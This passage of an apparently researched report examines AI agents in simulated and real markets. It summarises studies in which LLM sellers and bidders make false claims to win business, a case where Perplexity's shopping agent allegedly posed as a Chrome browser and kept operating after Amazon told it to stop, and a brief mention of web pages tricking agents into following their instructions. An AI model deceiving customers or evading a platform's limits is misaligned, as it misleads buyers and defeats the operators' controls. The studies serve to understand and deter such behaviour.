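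Without liability, the market largely broke down when agents met only once, unless the experts had instructions to value everyone's total gain. With liability, all customers took part. Over 16 rounds, most customers took part even without liability because experts cut their prices, but fraud continued. Erlei and Meub did not test liability in these longer markets.

A rule that let customers verify which treatment they had received worked no better than no rule. In theory, this rule helps because customers can use an expert's prices to work out what it will do, but the AI customers looked only at how low the prices were.

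| Price of cheap / expensive treatment | Expert's profit on each | What a selfish expert does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 2 |

The second list looks cheaper but leaves the customer worse off by 3. Customers that choose it give business to the experts most likely to cheat them.

Reputation had only small and inconsistent effects. Customers who could recognise an expert from earlier rounds often suffered slightly less undertreatment and overcharging, but received more unnecessary expensive treatments. Reputation was private, so a cheated customer could not warn others. Verification and reputation both helped more consistently in experiments with people.

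The goal the experts were given mattered most. Experts told to value fairness or total gain almost never cheated. Honesty instructions had only a weak effect in Diagon, but its posters had to guess at quality, while these experts always knew the correct treatment. The instructions also differed, because Erlei and Meub changed the experts' goals. A platform usually can't do that, since sellers write their own agents' instructions, but it can make sellers liable for bad work if it can prove the work was bad.

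### When lying wins customers

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a market where nobody checks what sellers say. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents compete for a client's contract. In one scenario, the client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge at least $6,500, so both have a reason to lie. The client, played by GPT-4o, reads only the bidders' statements and never learns whether they are true.

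A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as an auditor, compares each statement with the bidder's true abilities and costs and counts the false claims. Human experts who checked 50 sessions mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

After a session, one bidder reviews the result and rewrites its own instructions once. The table averages the study's results for six models whose original instructions did not mention deception.

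| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Wins rose sixfold, but lying was already common and rose only slightly, so most of the improvement may have come from better pitches rather than more lies. In an earlier test without rewriting, bidders explicitly allowed to deceive lied more but did not win noticeably more often.

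The low starting point also exaggerates the gain. In the single-pitch sessions used for comparison, the two bidders' win rates add up to 12% at most, so the client apparently rejected both bidders most of the time. One of the deception measures is unreliable too. A single-pitch session has only one turn, so the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing a falsehood, but for the model Qwen the study reports 88% of sessions and 52% of turns.

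Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare honest agents can't displace it. The experiment did not test this, because no agents left or multiplied and each rewrote its instructions only once.

The study included no rule that punished lying. In the closest test, rewriting agents were advised not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, although the client could never catch them. Agents with this advice lied in fewer turns but made more false claims per session, between 5.3 and 5.4 for two models, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice.

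In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead used training to reward winning messages. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages per item, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

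Another AI model checked the trained models' messages against the original product description, biography or article. These are the results for the second method.

| Messages flagged | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
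| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The large percentages mostly represent small absolute changes. A 14% increase in misleading pitches means about three more per thousand. Qwen's social media posts show the clearest increase, from 17 to 49 posts in a set of 1,024, while Llama's became more accurate. The study's summary reports a 6.3% sales gain alongside the 14% rise in misleading pitches, but the two figures come from different training methods.

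The effect also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, on average misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real buyers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same rate as the simulated buyers. A seller would therefore have a commercial reason to train its agent this way, and would get a few more false claims along with the extra sales. The result doesn't show that people prefer false claims, since most of these descriptions contained none that the checker could detect.

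Instructing the models to stay truthful did not prevent the increases. When El and Zou tried to train another model through OpenAI's service, a company rule blocked their election material. They found no such restriction for sales or social media.

### Making lies cost sales

A platform can discourage lying without knowing the truth if it can make enough use of customers' complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online market in which AI merchants write their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, merchants instructed to be honest still invented features in 63–80% of listings.

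A simple penalty for complaints would also hurt honest sellers, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's customers do so. If each round's penalty is half the complaint rate, and ratings recover a tenth of the distance to the maximum each round, the seller's rating settles at

1 − 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.75

or 3.75 stars out of five, although the seller never lied.

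Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints below a threshold and punish highly rated sellers more:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where ratings run from 0 to 1, c sets the overall strength, and the penalty is zero when complaints are below 7.5%. The honest seller now loses nothing. With c at 0.5, a seller with a complaint rate of 17.5% loses 0.23 if its rating is 1 and 0.086 if its rating is 0.2, or about 1.2 and 0.4 stars.

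Top sellers face a larger penalty because customers examine their claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. The factor of 3.6 is based on the assumption that misled customers of the least trusted seller are 4.6 times as likely to complain as those of the most trusted seller. A platform can't observe this ratio directly and would have to estimate it, perhaps from audits.

The penalty protected buyers even when merchants kept lying, because liars' ratings fell and they made fewer sales. To change the merchants' behaviour, the researchers sent a short note to those whose ratings had fallen, asking them to reconsider anything that might have hurt their reputation or sales. Merchants who received it then invented far fewer features, while those whose ratings never fell kept lying. A placebo note with the same timing did not have the same effect, and neither did stating the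 penalty rule in the merchants' instructions.

In this market, the penalty alone shifted business to honest sellers, and the penalty and note together made dishonest sellers adapt. A platform could send such a note as an ordinary alert, but a seller could program its agent to ignore it.

Other rules remove the reward for lying about preferences. For example, when agents rank the jobs they want, a platform can assign the jobs so that no agent gains from a false ranking. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that such rules work better with language-model agents than with people, who often misunderstand them. But these rules don't prevent other lies, such as a merchant falsely claiming that a product has a waterproof coating.

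### Changed populations and changed behaviour

Only Diagon removed agents and copied others, but the remaining studies are not all alike.

| Study | What could change | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Which agents were present, and how they behaved | 24 rounds |
| Chiu and colleagues | Behaviour and shares of business | 100 rounds |
| Erlei and Meub | Behaviour and shares of business | 1 or 16 rounds |
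| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's instructions | One rewrite |
| El and Zou | The model itself, through training on winning messages | One pass through the training data |
| Yang and colleagues | Merchants' claims and shares of sales | Repeated rounds |

El and Zou's training involved both selection and adaptation, because the audience selected among messages and the model learned from the winning messages. If a company then used the trained model for all its sales agents, they would all change without any of them going bankrupt.

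Diagon can't separate the two processes because Liu and colleagues did not run a version without replacement or one that removed agents at random. In the arithmetic market, such a control showed that chance alone produced much of the leading founder's apparent success. The same comparison in Diagon would show whether fast turnover lowered quality because the market copied the wrong agents or because any rapid turnover disrupts trade.

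All these studies used models that are small or no longer the newest. Better models might judge work more accurately, which would reduce underpayment in Diagon, but they might also lie more convincingly. Short runs may also miss slow effects. Liu and colleagues chose 24 rounds because wealth rankings and trading patterns had settled by then, but they note that trust between agents might keep changing.

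The results most useful to a real platform hold across many versions of a market, such as lower bids under open prices. The exact sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on invented budgets, complaint rates and customers. Results that depend on how one model responds to its instructions could change when that model is updated.

The simulations also leave out moving to a rival platform and returning under another name, two common responses to an unwelcome rule. A new name could undermine any penalty based on reputation. If new accounts start at three stars, a merchant whose rating has fallen to one can raise it to three by opening a new account, unless the platform makes new accounts expensive or difficult to obtain.

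## Rewards and entry rules on live platforms: curl, X, Amazon and eBay

Some platform operators have tried to deter unwanted automated work by removing the money that attracts it, and others by banning automated visitors. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

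### The flood of 2025

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty on HackerOne, paying people who reported genuine security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Stenberg reports that the program uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each.

Language models then made it possible to write a convincing report with almost no effort. One report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that curl does not contain and included faked output from a debugging tool. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, and that only 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. In earlier years the genuine share had been above 15%.

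Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours. If a report takes 3.5 people an hour each, the work per genuine vulnerability is

at 15% genuine: 3.5 / 0.15 ≈ 23 hours

at 5% genuine: 3.5 / 0.05 = 70 hours

Stenberg first tried other rules. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers the reputation of users who send bad reports, but that matters little to someone with a disposable account. On 31 January 2026 he ended the reward and moved reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

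### Who stops when the money stops

Whether ending a reward drives away careless reporters but keeps experts depends on what other reasons each group has for reporting. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns $1,000. A careless reporter spends $1 on an AI-written report with a 2% chance of being confirmed, and an expert does $400 worth of work for a 50% chance. The last column adds a $50 deposit that reporters lose if the project rejects the report.

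| Reporter | Expected gain with reward | Without reward | With reward and deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | +$19 | −$1 | −$30 |
| Expert | +$100 | −$400 | +$75 |

Without the reward, the expert loses more than the careless reporter and will continue only if reporting is worth at least $400 in other ways, such as a salary or professional standing. The deposit removes only the careless reporter. Stenberg rejected charging people to report because international payments and refunds create work, and because a charge would also deter some people who had found real problems. In 2025 he expected curl to lose some highly skilled researchers if it ended the reward.

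### What happened after the reward ended

| Period | Where to report | Reports received | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with reward | HackerOne | About half the rate of May 2026 | Under 5% confirmed |
| February 2026, no reward | GitHub | Large fall | Some slop |
| March to May 2026, no reward | HackerOne | More than one a day by May | About 15–16% confirmed, almost no slop |

The first results were unclear. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the reward might not make much difference. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (February 12, 2026), he wrote that reports had become less frequent but that the move to GitHub could be the reason. GitHub proved unsuitable, partly because the team could not publish invalid reports there, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the reward.

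The number of reports then rose well above its 2025 level, and their quality recovered. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) announced the end of AI slop, although nearly all reporters were now using AI. In 2025, about five of every 100 reports were confirmed, which left 95 unconfirmed. At twice the volume and a 16% confirmation rate, 32 of 200 are confirmed and the unconfirmed total rises to 168. The team thus had more unconfirmed reports to read than before, although many described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

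### Better tools or a better rule?

When a reader asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had no comparison group, unlike Nasdaq, which cut its rebate in some stocks and kept it in others, but evidence from other projects supports his explanation.

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that users filed with 101 open-source projects since the start of 2024. They identified 3,000 in which AI had played a part. Among those that maintainers clearly accepted or rejected, the share that were valid rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects and in how reporters used AI. These were ordinary reports in public bug trackers, so the end of curl's reward can't explain the rise.

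The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the share of reports without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped to reproduce the problem, but not when it had helped only with the writing. Even so, maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated demonstrations they evaluated, compared with 5.1% of the others.

Better tools can also explain why the number of reports rose without a reward. Suppose someone values public credit for a confirmed flaw at $40. A 2% chance of credit is then worth 80 cents, less than the $1 cost of a careless report. If a better model raises the chance to 16%, the expected credit is worth $6.40, enough to justify spending $5 on a more careful report.

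The reward was probably not the only cause of the original flood either. In HackerOne's figures, reports to other paying projects, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. At the conference where Stenberg spoke in February, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid anything.

But rewards may still attract bad reports even with better tools. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting some reports to its paid open-source program because a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had warned about invented bugs as early as March, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. By then curl, which did not pay for reports,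 was receiving little slop. Google's program covers different software and attracts different people, so the contrast is only weak evidence about the effect of rewards.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, stopped offering rewards for security bug reports because an outside fund stopped paying for them, not to deter bad reports, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Comparing its reports before and after the change with those of projects that still pay would come closer to isolating the effect of money.

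### Whether good reporters left

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The two totals are not fully comparable, since the 2026 figure includes flaws found by scans the project requested.

The mix of reporters could also have changed in ways that can't be seen from the total. If ten experts left and 50 newcomers with good AI tools arrived, confirmed findings could still rise. Stenberg says most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent it one before. An Anthropic employee using the company's own scanner reported the most serious flaw of the year, which could in rare conditions let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Her job gave her reasons to look for flaws whether or not curl paid.

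Curl publishes reports after handling them, so researchers could check whether the accounts that earned rewards before 2026 still report, and whether they now report to projects that pay. Without that check, the evidence shows that good reports continued after the reward ended, but not whether the same people sent them.

### Real flaws that hardly matter

Better reports created a new problem, because even a trivial flaw, if genuine, takes hours of the team's limited time. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The reports held back during July did not all arrive when curl reopened in August. In his newsletter of 14 August, Stenberg described the frequency of reports as still rather low, with one new case of slop. Some reporters may have turned to other projects, since security teams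 that kept accepting reports saw little slowdown.

By October he was describing an "avalanche". From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a known flaw, so reports of the most serious flaws stay private.

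In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The scanner had found real defects in 41 cases but wrongly reported most of them as vulnerabilities. Curl had also begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so its confirmation rate can fall without reports getting worse.

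### Making reporters pay in effort

Other bug bounty platforms have kept their rewards and made reporting harder. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several examples. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit and refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the flaw. The Node.js program blocked newcomers with no record of valid reports.

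They argue that such rules can harm the software companies they are meant to protect. In their model, expert researchers and criminal attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Researchers join until the expected payoff from taking part equals the cost that the rules impose:

payoff(n) = participation cost

where n is the number of experts. The payoff falls as more experts compete, so a higher cost means fewer of them. Attackers never use the platform and pay nothing, so they win the race more often.

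The company's total cost is the sum of the damage from attacks, the rewards it pays, and the cost of reading reports. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9.

| Reading cost per unit of search effort | Total cost, mild rules | Total cost, strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 |

Total cost rises in a straight line as reading becomes more expensive, by 9.25 per unit under mild rules and 3.68 under strict ones. The strict rules therefore pay for themselves once the reading cost is above

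1.177 / (9.25 − 3.68) ≈ 0.21

The units have meaning only inside the model. Companies that would suffer more from an attack have a higher break-even point, so strict rules are more likely to hurt them.

However, the model leaves out the main reason for these rules, which is that they can drive out careless reporters and keep experts, as the deposit did in the earlier example. It assumes that the number of reports depends on how hard the experts search, so a rule can reduce junk only by reducing expert work. Whether a real rule does more good than harm depends on how much it burdens each kind of reporter, which Oyama and colleagues did not model.

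### Payments to post on X

Some cryptocurrency apps gave users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, tokens and perks for promoting projects in their posts, as Social Media Today describes. X ended these rewards on 15 January 2026 by banning the apps and cutting off their access to its API, the interface through which outside programs use the network. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blaming the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam".

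Kaito, one of the largest of these businesses, soon announced that it would close its paid-posting product, according to Unchained. The ban thus removed at least one important source of payment. On the day of the ban, Bier predicted that users would notice an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

The effect should depend on how a bot makes money. Bots that posted only to collect tokens have lost their income, but bots that advertise scams make money from their victims and can continue. X itself has also paid some subscribers since 2023 for posts that attract attention, which gives people a reason to automate popular posts and replies.

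X's earlier rule on access shows how a fee can remove the wrong bots. In 2023 X ended general free use of its API because, its owner Elon Musk said, scammers were abusing it. It kept a small free allowance for posting and charged $100 a month for the next level. Suppose a volunteer runs a bot that reads and answers users' questions and earns nothing, while a spam bot brings in $500 a month. The fee removes the volunteer's bot, but the spammer can pay it, or avoid it by having a program operate an ordinary browser. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would have to count useful and harmful bots before and after the change, but the change also made X's data more expensive to collect.

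### Shops and services that refuse outside agents

Some operators ban outside agents instead of changing what they earn. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept operating it on Amazon's site after being told to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily sided with Amazon, on the grounds that Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's.

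| Platform | Who is excluded | Who may stay | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Comet and other unapproved shopping agents | Amazon's own assistant, Rufus | An appeals court had suspended the order against Perplexity |
| eBay | "Buy-for-me agents" and bots that order without human review | Agents with eBay's permission | Ban in force since 20 February |
| WhatsApp | General-purpose chatbots that use its interface for businesses | Meta AI, from WhatsApp's owner | European Commission investigating, and Meta offering rivals paid access in Europe |

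The European Commission opened its case in December 2025 over concerns that Meta was using WhatsApp to shut out competing AI services. Meta argued that it had built the interface for businesses to answer their customers, that chatbots put a heavy load on it, and that people could reach those chatbots in other ways. Meta later offered chatbots paid access instead of a ban, but the fee may still exclude any chatbot that earns less per message than Meta charges.

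### Whose agent is it?

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that companies that already dominate search, communication and shopping will favor agents that serve the companies themselves. They expect such agents to collect more data about users, make it harder to switch services and strengthen the companies' position. They advocate agents that users control.

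The conflict arises when, for example, a buyer chooses between two kettles on a platform that takes a 15% commission. Kettle A costs $30 and is worth $45 to the buyer. Kettle B costs $40 and is worth $46 to the buyer, and its seller pays the platform $2 for advertising when it sells.

| Product | Buyer's gain | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | $15 | $4.50 |
| Kettle B | $6 | $8.00 |

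An agent that works for the buyer and one designed to maximise the platform's income may recommend different products. If the platform admits only its own agent, the buyer may never learn what the buyer's agent would have recommended.

Banning the platforms' agents alone would not solve this, because outside developers can also take payments from sellers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar accept that companies trying to displace today's platforms could build the same kind of agent. They therefore call for wide public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work safely across services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

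The platforms have serious reasons to control entry too. An agent with a customer's password can expose the account if its developer has poor security or if a malicious web page tricks the agent into following the page's instructions. Automated buyers can use stolen cards or buy up all of a shop's scarce goods. Amazon also argued that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience, and a shop may have to handle the complaint when an outside agent orders the wrong item.

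These reasons justify security checks, purchase limits and a clear rule about who pays for mistakes. They are weaker reasons to exclude an agent that meets these conditions, especially if the platform's own agent doesn't have to meet them. Amazon has tested a service called "Buy for Me", which places orders on other companies' websites.

### Why a ban can favor hidden agents

A platform can most easily block the agents that identify themselves. Suppose 60 shopping agents declare what they are and 40 hide it by imitating a person using a browser. If a ban stops 95% of the declared agents and 20% of the hidden ones, 3 declared and 32 hidden agents remain. The ban has cut the total by 65% but raised the hidden agents' share from 40% to 91%.

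The share of agents that hide their automation can then grow, as honest agents learn that they lose access by declaring themselves. This happened to curl when it asked reporters to admit to using AI. A platform's records may show automated traffic falling even as some of it becomes harder to recognise.

Identification schemes try to make declarations reliable. One basis for them is HTTP Message Signatures, which Stenberg says curl now supports experimentally. The sender signs chosen parts of a web request with a secret key, and the receiver can check that nobody has altered those parts on the way. The Web Bot Auth proposal uses these signatures to identify a bot's operator. A shop could then set limits for each operator, hold it responsible for fraud and withdraw access from one agent without blocking the rest.

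A valid signature proves who holds a key, but it doesn't show whom the agent serves or whether it will behave well. A dishonest operator can register a new key unless registration is expensive or difficult, and an agent that imitates a browser can omit the signature. A platform could also use the signatures to find and exclude competitors. Agents in the Diagon market similarly used disclosed identities to favor their own model family.

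Whether agents identify themselves therefore depends on how the platform treats the ones that do. Suppose access is worth $1 to an agent, hidden agents get in 80% of the time, and hiding carries an expected penalty of ten cents, so hiding is worth 70 cents. If the platform admits 5% of declared agents, declaring is worth five cents, and agents hide. If it admits 95% and security checks cost each declared agent ten cents, declaring is worth 85 cents, which is more than hiding.
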